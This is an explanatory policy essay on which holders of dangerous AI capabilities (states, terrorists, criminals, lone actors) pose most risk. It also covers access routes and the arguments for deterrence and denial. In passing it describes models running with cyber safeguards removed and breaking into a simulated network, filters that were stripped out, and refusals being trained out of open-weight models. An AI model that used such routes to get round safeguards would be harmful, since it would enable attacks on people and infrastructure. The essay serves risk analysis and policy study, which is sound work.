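# Dangerous AI capabilities in the hands of non-state groups: who holds them, how many hold them, and why both matter

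## Dangerous AI capabilities and the parties that could hold them

Dangerous AI capabilities are things an AI model can do that would help its user cause serious harm, such as breaking into the computers behind essential services, making a biological or chemical weapon, or planning an attack. Most also have peaceful uses, so the danger depends on the user as well as the model. An engineer defending an electricity network looks for the same flaws as an attacker, and a vaccine researcher needs much of the same knowledge as someone making a biological weapon.

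A holder of a dangerous AI capability is anyone able to use it, whether they run their own copy of the model or use someone else's service. Some holders are governments and companies. Others are non-state actors, people or groups that act without being a government, and in this debate the term mostly means terrorists and criminals. If a model could find ways into power grids, a government that cared mainly about the number of holders would limit the model to a few, whoever they were. A government that cared mainly about who the holders were would share it freely with friends and focus on keeping it from a short list of enemies.

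### What frontier models can do in late 2026

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have gone furthest in cyberattack. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale for severe harm. According to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models, from earlier in the year, could find flaws and pieces of an attack but could not carry out a whole attack by themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the same jump in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed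 run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the models ran without their cyber safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Zero Energy also imitates a corporate network, and attacking the control systems that run turbines and water pumps is a further step. In September, *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the situation with those systems as "not disastrous just yet". In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research that showed progress.

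OpenAI rates Astra one level lower, at High, for biological and chemical weapons, meaning the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A Critical rating would mean it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the engineering without a person. Astra passed three of OpenAI's four tests for High and none of the four for Critical. It scored 56% on 322 questions about virology experiments that go wrong, while 36 specialists averaged 22%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a similar test, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biology rather than a step up. These scores all come from written questions and do not measure uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with a model than with the other means available to them. OpenAI calls its High rating precautionary,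 since laboratory trials might change it. Chemical weapons get even less scrutiny, because OpenAI tests mainly biology and applies the result to both. OpenAI does not rate models on attack planning. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection of essays by American and Chinese researchers, Kyle Chan expects models to help groups choose targets and adjust plans to the likely response. OpenAI has published a comparison of how safely its models handle requests to plan violence, but this measures their willingness to help, not the quality of the plans.

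### The kinds of holder

The developer is always the first to hold a dangerous capability, and the best equipped. It has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with the weights can run and alter the model. It also has versions that the public never sees. SecureBio tested one such version, a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra from which OpenAI had left out every biological safeguard.

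Governments could also hold dangerous capabilities. The developer's own government can buy access, negotiate for it or demand it by law. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the US government in June 2026 to offer Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Allied states tend to get access by invitation. The UK already has, since its institute ran the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. Adversary states may have models of their own, though which states count as adversaries depends on the country making the judgment. For American writers, the main one is China. US and British government testers monitor Chinese models, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

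Small pariah states don't fit neatly into either category. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) groups them with terrorists as "rogue actors" and notes that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, much as a criminal gang would. *Democratizing harm*, an older Brookings study, named non-state actors such as terrorist, hacking and drug-trafficking groups as likely users of cheap AI tools that only well-funded states had been able to build a few years before.

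The table compares the eight kinds of holder. Its entries are tendencies, and individual cases will break them.

| Holder | Aims | Resources | What it stands to lose | Tracing an attack to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Profit, research, reputation | The model itself, chips, expert staff | The business, and its staff's liberty | Likely: it keeps records and the police can reach it |
| Developer's own government | Defence, intelligence, military advantage | Armed forces, spy agencies, legal power over the developer | Trade, alliances, its own cities and grid | Possible, though its agencies know how to hide |
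| Allied states | Much the same, and good relations with the developer's country | Varied; many depend on the developer for access | The alliance and the access | Possible; partners share intelligence |
| Adversary states | Advantage over the developer's country, and safety from it | Their own models, chips and hackers | As much as any other state | Possible but slow, and they can deny it |
| Small pariah states | Survival of the regime, money, leverage | Small economies, sometimes skilled hackers | The regime; little trade is left to cut off | Possible; the list of suspects is short |
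| Terrorist groups | Political or religious ends; for some, mass death | Usually little money or expertise | Members and havens, which some will sacrifice | Easy if the group claims the attack, hard if it poses as someone else |
| Criminal groups | Money | From a few people to large organisations | Income, liberty, the economy they live off | Hard to tie to named people, and many live out of reach |
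| Lone individuals | Grievance, ideology, money, curiosity | Their own savings and skills | Liberty and life, which some discount | Hard to foresee; often possible afterwards |

Whether deterrence can work depends on the factors in the last two columns. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes it not worth doing, so it requires a target that has something to lose and can be identified. If either condition is missing, the remaining option is denial, which means withholding the means or making the act likely to fail. Nonproliferation policy is the first kind of denial, since it tries to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more holders.

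AI may make attacks harder to trace, whichever party launches them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this of AI-assisted attacks, and think an attacker who counts on it will be more willing to strike. Chan raises the case of a group that attacks one country and makes the attack look like the work of another. Deterrence would then do harm, because the threatened response would fall on a state that did nothing. Chan's remedy is an emergency line between Washington and Beijing.

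Another contributor to the Brookings essays, Qi Haotian, doubts that state and non-state holders can be separated as cleanly as they are in a table. Models, talent and cloud computing cross borders, and private companies and individual developers often stand between a state's rules and a non-state user. Qi also holds that harm depends on more than AI. Tools for biological design, for example, are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily. This is a reason to read the table's resources column carefully. Chan notes that several hundred dollars buys the use of a frontier model, so money now hardly separates the holders in their access to AI, but laboratories, materials, trained people and time still separate them in their ability to cause harm.

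### Why a criminal is not a small terrorist

Criminals and terrorists both act outside the law with fewer means than a state, but their interests in a catastrophe are close to opposite. An extortionist's profit rises with the damage only up to a point and then falls, because extortion requires a victim who can pay, a bank or exchange to move the money through, and shops to spend it in. A gang that shut down a hospital's computers for a week might collect a ransom. If it blacked out a whole country for months, it would cut off its own payments and have soldiers as well as detectives pursuing it.

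A group that wants mass death has no reason to limit how many people it kills. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. It asked for no ransom. Hendrycks and colleagues use the case to argue that a similar group with AI help could do far worse. Groups that want mass death are a minority even among terrorists, many of whom want concessions or popular support and would lose both by killing on that scale.

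The same party can be a serious danger with one capability and a minor one with another. Disease is the clearest example. A pathogen copies itself and spreads beyond the place of release, so a criminal could not aim it or stop it once the victim had paid, and might well catch it. Criminals therefore have little use for a model's help with biology, but a great deal of use for its help with hacking.

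Two things weaken this reassurance. Criminals make mistakes, and an attack on one company can spread to others they didn't mean to hit. Also, a gang that doesn't want the grid to fail may still sell access to it to someone who does. The record of what both kinds of group have done with AI so far is a better guide than their incentives.

### Routes to access, and what the developer still controls

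People ordinarily use a frontier model through an account on a hosted service. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can see what people ask, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether. It can also treat users differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that OpenAI can make Astra refuse more for people it has flagged as high-risk. Axios reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 automatically passes certain questions on hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Developers also use vetted access, releasing a capability only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical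 research must apply for Mythos.

Developers layer these controls because each can fail. When SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer biological filters off, the model refused only about 2% of the hazardous requests in one test. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them, as the versions with full production safeguards already had. One company's strict controls can't solve the problem alone. Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which a group looks for the least restrictive system available in either the United States or China.

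Illicitly resold access runs through the same hosted service, but the user is not the person who opened the account. The developer's filters still apply to each request. Its identity checks no longer help, because they identify the account holder rather than the user, and when the developer closes one account, the reseller can open another.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Before release, the developer can test the model, leave hazardous material out of the training data and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. After release, the developer cannot monitor the model, withdraw it or count its holders, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away. Users still need computers powerful enough to run the model, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium.

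Stolen weights give the thief, and at first no one else, nearly the same freedom as openly released weights. The developer can exercise control only before the theft, through measures such as the encryption and stricter isolation that OpenAI adopted for Astra. An intelligence service that steals weights has good reason to guard its copy, so the theft may add only one holder as long as the copy stays secret, whereas an open release adds an unknown number.

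In distillation, one party trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, usually through ordinary accounts and without taking the stronger model's weights. The stronger model's developer can look for the pattern of questions and block it, and such requests are among those that Claude Fable 5 routes to a weaker model. But the developer has no control over the finished copy, which lacks the original's filters and account checks.

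Last, a state can supply a group with an account, a copy of a model or a finished tool, as states have long supplied arms. If the model is the state's own, no outside developer has any control over it. Other governments can still threaten the supplying state if they can show where the capability came from.

### Four positions

Writers who accept most of these facts still disagree about policy, partly because they disagree about which holders to fear and partly because they disagree about the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more once it is widely available.

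Hendrycks and colleagues would deter rival states by threatening sabotage, and would deny dangerous capabilities to terrorists and small pariah states. A second camp sees adversary states as the greater danger and would make it the first priority to keep the strongest models and chips from them. A third fears a monopoly more than misuse and would spread access among several parties so that none can dominate the others. A fourth thinks restrictions can only delay the spread of a capability. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer, and this camp would use it to build resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, whoever makes them.

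## Why the number of holders alone does not give the risk

Each of the four positions depends on a judgement about how much danger one more holder adds. Probability theory can't provide that judgement, but it shows what the judgement must take into account and why the number of holders is not enough.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Suppose that n parties hold a dangerous capability. Let p₁ be the chance that the first causes a catastrophe with it in a given year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on up to pₙ. The chance that the first holder causes no catastrophe is then 1 − p₁. If the holders act independently, so that one holder's conduct gives no clue to another's, multiplying these terms together gives the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. The remainder is P, the chance that at least one does:

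P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When all the chances are small, P is close to their sum, so each new holder adds roughly its own p. That p is the product of three chances: that the holder tries (intent), that a holder who tries can mount the attack with the model's help (ability given access), and that no filter, police force or defender at the target stops it (restraint and defence fail). Deterrence aims to reduce the first chance, safeguards and policing aim to reduce the third, and nonproliferation aims to limit n, the number of holders.

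The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. A terrorist group has a 50% chance of trying to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance of being able to, and a 50% chance of getting past the defences, so the probability that it causes one is 5%. A state is certain to be able to and faces the same defences, but has only a 0.2% chance of trying, so its probability is 0.1%. The state is five times as likely as the group to have the ability, but one-fiftieth as likely to cause a catastrophe.

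| Holders (invented figures) | Chance for each, per year | Chance of at least one catastrophe, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five states | 0.1% | about 0.5% |
| The same five states and one terrorist group | 0.1% for each state, 5% for the group | about 5.5% |
| A thousand vetted firms | 0.001% | about 1% |
| Ten would-be attackers reached by an open release | 1% | about 9.6% |

Going from five holders to six multiplies the risk by eleven because the sixth is a terrorist group. A thousand firms together add less risk than that one group. An open release might put a model on millions of computers, but in this example only ten of the new holders add much to the risk. The number of holders of the same kind still matters, since twenty such attackers would bring the chance of catastrophe to about 18%. The number of attempts matters too. If a model makes attacks cheap enough for one gang to launch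 a hundred in a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%.

New holders can also lower the risk from existing ones. Suppose the thousand firms use the model to repair their systems, which cuts each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.5%. The combined risk from attackers and firms is then about 5.8%, compared with 9.6% when only the attackers have the model. If the firms' access did not improve defence, the combined risk would be about 10.5%. The effect of wider access therefore depends on who gets it and how they use it.

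### Damage depends on the holder too

The formula treats all catastrophes alike, but the holders most likely to cause one may not be those who could do the most damage. If an attack by a holder would kill D people, that holder's expected toll is p × D, and the total is the sum of these over all holders. If an attack by the state would kill 100 million people and one by the terrorist group 100,000, the state's expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year (0.1% of 100 million) and the group's is 5,000 (5% of 100,000).

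The holder's identity thus affects the calculation in two ways, which here point in opposite directions. The group is fifty times as likely to act, but the state has twenty times the expected toll. This is one reason people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whom to fear. At 5% a year, an attack by the group becomes more likely than not within fourteen years, while an attack by the state would take about seven centuries to reach the same probability. People will concentrate on the group or the state depending on whether they want to prevent the next catastrophe or the worst one. Neither calculation includes the harm a single holder could do by using a monopoly to dominate everyone else, even without killing anyone.

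### Holders who mean well

A holder can cause a catastrophe without wanting one. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. All twenty want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one judges that the benefits are greater and goes ahead, which affects the whole world.

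In their model, each of N parties can take some action alone. The action has a true value V, which is the same whoever takes it. Nobody knows V, so each party estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. When V is negative, each party has some chance p of wrongly judging it positive. The chance that at least one party acts is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the earlier formula with every p equal. If the errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, a single party wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that someone acts rises to about 50% with four parties and about 97% with twenty.

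The most optimistic party decides for everyone, even though none of these parties is selfish or biased and their estimates are too low as often as too high. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to become more accurate while its highest estimate drifts further above the truth. Growth brings little benefit to offset this, because when an action really is good, someone in a large group will almost always take it anyway.

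Bostrom and colleagues also give real examples. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a couple of dozen in 1859, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of an American magazine, the *Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was making the Cold War worse. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether that was a mistake.

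Releasing the weights of a powerful AI model has the same structure. If ten developers each have such a model and nine judge it too dangerous to release, the tenth can still release its own, and no one can undo that. The risk here depends on how many parties can release a model, which is far fewer than can use one. But a single mistaken release can give the model to all ten attackers in the table.

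Under the proposed remedy, the "principle of conformity", a party in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning, although that is risky when the evidence is itself dangerous. Another is for each party to correct its own estimate by assuming that it is the most optimistic of the group, much as a careful bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems worth. In one version of the model, a party should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations when there are two parties, and above 1 when there are four.

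Finally, a party can keep its own opinion but let the group decide what to do, through existing laws, a vote, or a guess at how a vote would go. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since tall people are no more optimistic than others. It also notes a weakness of national laws, which is that if each country makes its own rules, the most permissive country decides for the rest. This applies to model releases because people can download weights across borders.

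The same paper raises two objections. The first is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority. Under a principle of conformity, Galileo might have had to obey the Church. Daniel Ellsberg would seemingly have had to keep the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, from the public, since most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The second is that a principle that helps groups act together also helps groups that are already too powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. The paper partly answers this by suggesting that the vote could include everyone the action affects. It also acknowledges that removing the curse could make things worse where people already defer too much to authority.

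Others reject more of the argument. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone as usually beneficial, and *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that the curse is not a general flaw of collective action, because parties who know they are fallible can allow for it. The appeal to history is most convincing where others can correct a mistake. Astronomers could test Galileo's claims and reject them if they were wrong, but a developer can't release a model to see its effects and then withdraw it. None of the remedies works on terrorists, who are not trying to serve the common good.

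### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The number of holders would matter most if almost anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explores this possibility with a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which physics allows anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

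Secrecy would fail in that world, because other scientists would rediscover the method. Banning the materials would mean policing every household. Most people would never want to build a bomb, but Bostrom expects that some would, including extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what would happen, and that they would destroy many cities. The hardest to stop would be the people and groups Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". Deterrence would not work on them, because they would act to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

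Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes the way it governs itself. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features: states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law in secret, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

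Reducing the number of dangerous people would help little in such a world. If a thousand attackers each have a 1% chance of success in a year, the chance of at least one success is 99.996%. Halving their number lowers it only to 99.3%. To be safe, a government would have to find nearly all of them or stop nearly every attempt. Bostrom therefore concludes that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", possibly in place before the invention appears. The paper describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor the wearers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, an online discussion of the draft, treated this as a hypothetical and raised the concern that people would report it as a recommendation.

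Bostrom also suggests narrower measures for particular technologies. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Offering an AI model through a hosted service instead of releasing its weights follows the same idea.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also warns against basing policy on extreme cases. The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that the world is heading towards easy nukes, though it can't rule out a sudden discovery. Worldwide surveillance would also be dangerous, because whoever ran it would hold enormous power over everyone else, and living under it might turn some people against the society it was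 supposed to protect.

Governments can keep track of the few parties capable of making a real atomic bomb. In the "easy nukes" thought experiment, almost anyone could make such a weapon, so the outcome would depend on even the rarest motives in the population. Judging whether AI could bring about anything similar requires evidence about what small groups can do with it.

### Models that count attackers by type

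Most real weapons fall between these extremes. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) examines which attackers matter most there by modeling a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. Powerful actors are much less numerous than weak ones, but they are more likely to complete each step. In the model, if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

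Suppose, in another invented example, that one state has a 90% chance of completing each step, that 10,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance, and that all of them try. With five steps, the state has a 59% chance of finishing the chain, while the amateurs can expect 0.1 successes between them. With four steps, the state's chance rises only to 66%, but the amateurs can expect one success, and with three steps they can expect ten. In this example, an AI model that took over one or two of the five steps would increase the danger and make the amateurs its main source. Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. Help with the easy steps would then achieve little.

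Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out how a new biological agent would spread in the real world is far harder than any other step in developing one capable of global harm. Montague concludes that only a well-funded programme that set out to do harm could succeed, and that governments should look for such programmes instead of restricting large numbers of biologists. Montague thinks AI would not help much, because the missing information comes from slow and expensive testing. Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, reading them as finding that weak actors as a class make up most of the danger, but their abstract reports that result only for short chains of steps. They actually disagree about how hard the hardest step is and whether an attacker could avoid it, for example by using a known disease. Montague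 expects defenders to cope better with known diseases, since doctors would already know how to recognise and treat them.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts numbers on the threat from lone attackers, defined as individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The model multiplies the number of people with suitable education and money by their chances of succeeding in the laboratory, avoiding the obstacles outside it, wanting to make the attempt and starting an epidemic, and then by the deaths an epidemic would cause. Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI gives substantial help with both laboratory work and planning:

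| Righetti's central estimates | Without that help | With that help and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic from a lone attack, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of able people grows elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because most of the newly able have less training than the biology PhDs who could already do it. Righetti assumes that less-trained people are also less likely to try. So even in a model built around numbers, the risk also depends on who the able people are. The estimates are very uncertain, and their 90% ranges overlap. The annual chance runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower central figures, 0.1% and 0.6%.

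Righetti chose to focus on lone attackers partly because they have the most to gain from AI, and recommends separate analysis for states and larger groups. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author, who write that the field's focus on individuals leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

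*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks by attackers of different skill, from hobbyists upwards. Each model estimates risk by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains, the researchers estimate these factors first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers with AI of a given ability.

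In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. All four factors contributed across the set, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. A policy that only limited the number of attackers would not address the other three factors. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Nine cybersecurity experts they asked about one scenario disagreed much more about quantities, including the number of attackers, than about chances of success. The number of hostile holders is among the hardest parts of the calculation to estimate.

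### Where the assumptions fail

Holders rarely act independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model's help is good enough, in which case each of the ten attackers in the first table has a 10% chance of success, and that otherwise they all fail. Each attacker still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is about 6.5%, not 9.6%. With a thousand attackers, the original formula makes a catastrophe almost certain, whereas with the shared cause the chance can't exceed 10%. Sandberg and Nelson also treat their steps as independent. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's account of its cyber models, lists independence and defences that never improve among the models' simplifying assumptions, and notes that the models haven't been tested against real incidents.

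Holders can also make each other more dangerous. A state that learns of a rival's new weapon has more reason to build its own, and both are more likely to use them if they go to war. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* finds no evidence that any state has tried to develop a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's existence, but warns that deterrence could give states a reason to do so in an unstable world. Adding a sixth state to a group of five would then increase the risk from the other five as well as adding its own.

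Intent can also change. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* argues that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because more people will try as the means become easier. Righetti accounts for this by doubling the rate at which people without biology PhDs make an attempt once AI can help them. Righetti also estimates that roughly half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time an attack takes, so cutting the work from a year to three months would leave about four times as many still trying. The effect could be sharper among criminals. A reader of SaferAI's account objected that the number of attacks might soar once an attack became profitable enough. It is therefore risky to assume that a group that has shown no interest in a weapon so far will ignore it when it becomes easy to get.

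The most serious difficulty is that the largest expected tolls depend on the smallest probabilities, which nobody knows. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Those 81 years without nuclear use are what one would expect if the annual chance were 0.1%, but they would still happen about 8% of the time if it were 3%. In the invented example, the state has a higher expected toll than the terrorist group as long as its annual chance of causing a catastrophe is above 0.005%. The chance of 81 years without a catastrophe is 92% at an annual chance of 0.1% and 99.6% at 0.005%, so a record of that length can hardly show whether a state is above or below that threshold.

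## The case for deterring states and denying access to terrorists

A government that cannot measure how likely each holder is to attack can still ask what would stop that holder. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using threats to restrain what great powers intend to do, and limiting what less predictable holders are able to do. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

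A great power such as China has its own models, chips and hackers, so no American policy can keep it from having dangerous AI. But its leaders have cities, an economy and their own rule to lose, and threats to these can change their decisions. A terrorist group may care about none of those things, but it usually depends on a model that someone else built, and the builder can refuse to give it access. Governments treated nuclear weapons in much the same way. The United States could not disarm the Soviet Union, so it threatened to retaliate if attacked. It also helped to lock up the plutonium and enriched uranium that terrorists would have needed for a bomb, since threats might not deter them.

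The risk from each holder is the product of its intent and its ability, so a government can keep that risk small by greatly reducing whichever is easier to change.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish actors that threats can deter from those they can't, so their "rogue actors" include small pariah states as well as terrorists. North Korea fits this category awkwardly. Its rulers want to survive, and fear of the response has helped to keep them from restarting the Korean War. Threats have not stopped their hackers from stealing cryptocurrency, because nobody would go to war over a theft. North Korea resembles a terrorist group mainly in that other governments can still try to keep the best chips and models from it. The classification therefore depends partly on who already has the capability. If a group that threats can't deter gets hold of a model anyway, for instance after a developer releases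 the weights, neither deterrence nor denying access stops it.

### What a threat needs in order to work

An attacker may still attack even if a government can identify it and it has something to lose. The government must also be able to reach what the attacker would lose, and the attacker must value that, usually its own survival, more than what it expects to gain. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) add in *Deterring Terrorism* that the attacker must believe it will be left alone if it holds back, because an attacker that expects punishment either way has no reason for restraint.

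Great powers come closest to meeting all these conditions. They have territory, armed forces and governments that want to stay in power. Attribution is the condition they meet least well, since a state can deny a cyberattack and an engineered disease might at first look natural. Even so, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. American generals have said that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, and no rival seems willing to test that threat. This is consistent with successful deterrence, though rivals may also have had little to gain from causing a blackout in peacetime.

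Small pariah states have territory that others can attack and a regime to protect, but they are often already so heavily sanctioned that few further punishments are available short of war. A threat of war is believable as a response to a catastrophic attack, but much less so as a response to a long series of smaller ones.

Criminals want to live and to keep their money and freedom, so the difficulty in deterring them is finding and reaching them. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that police deter many potential criminals without catching every offender. A gang has less to fear if its host country refuses to arrest it, and threatening the host may then be more useful.

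Terrorist groups often claim their attacks, which settles attribution, and many have leaders, money and havens that a state can target. But their members may be willing to die. Lone attackers who expect to die are the hardest to influence, because a government can punish them only after the attack, when they may already be dead. They also have no organisation to protect and no leader who could agree to hold them back. A lone attacker who hopes to escape is much more like an ordinary criminal.

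### How far terrorists can be deterred

The US government's 2002 National Security Strategy stated that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva dispute the three usual reasons for this view: that terrorists are irrational, that they are too committed to fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" for retaliation.

Some research shows that terrorist groups rank their goals and choose tactics to advance them, whether or not individual members are rational. Deterrence can work on a group that reasons imperfectly, as long as expected losses and gains have enough influence on what it does.

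On commitment, they argue that analysts have focused too much on the suicide attacker in the last minutes before an attack. A large plot also needs financiers, suppliers, recruiters and sometimes a state sponsor, and many of these people value their money and freedom. Planning for the attacks of September 11, 2001 took about five years and included raising money, getting visas and taking flying lessons. Threats also work better early on, when a plot is less likely to succeed, because a participant weighs the expected punishment against the value of success multiplied by its probability. If a financier values success at 100 units, an expected punishment of 11 units is enough to deter them when the plot has a 10% chance of succeeding, but it takes more than 90 units when the chance is 90%.

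They argue that being unable to locate a group's members is less of an obstacle to deterrence than it seems, because a state can still harm the group's cause. It can help the group's opponents, block its fundraising or press other governments not to make concessions. Most groups care most about a local conflict, and an outside power can offer to stay out of that conflict as long as the group stays away from more dangerous allies.

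Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and US governments accommodated some of its aims on the condition that it not work with al-Qaida. Trager and Zagorcheva thought this pressure might even lead the group to give up information about al-Qaida's local operatives. The group signed a peace agreement with the government in 2014, which fits their account. Later events undercut another example, Hezbollah's 1996 agreement to stop attacking targets inside Israel, which Trager and Zagorcheva judged had generally worked. In July 2006, months after their article appeared, Hezbollah and Israel went to war, and Hezbollah again fired rockets at northern Israel.

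Trager and Zagorcheva accept that groups can't be deterred if they put their cause above everything else and their aims leave nothing to bargain over. They thought that, from the American point of view, only parts of the al-Qaida network fitted this description. Such a group may hold back for a while, but only to prepare a larger attack. These few groups include the kind most likely to want mass death, and one of them can add more to the total risk than many restrained holders. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that threats never work on terrorists, but right that a government can't rely on threats alone.

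Deterrence can still support denial by discouraging those who might supply a group. Trager and Zagorcheva expect even determined state sponsors to avoid helping with very large attacks, because the response would grow with the damage. A state considering giving terrorists a dangerous model would have the same reason to refrain. But AI might make Trager and Zagorcheva's approach less effective. If a model can provide advice that once required specialists, a group has fewer accomplices whom a government could frighten, catch or persuade to inform.

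The number of groups matters too, because a state has only so many investigators, diplomats and soldiers. If two groups both attack, they may realise that the state can't retaliate effectively against both. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that the state should threaten to concentrate on whichever proves more dangerous, so that each has a reason to be less violent than the other. But a threat has to be believable, and by their account the United States retaliated militarily only three times for about 2,400 anti-American terrorist incidents between 1983 and 1998. The scheme would also do little to deter hundreds of individuals who don't know of one another and aren't competing to be less dangerous than the rest.

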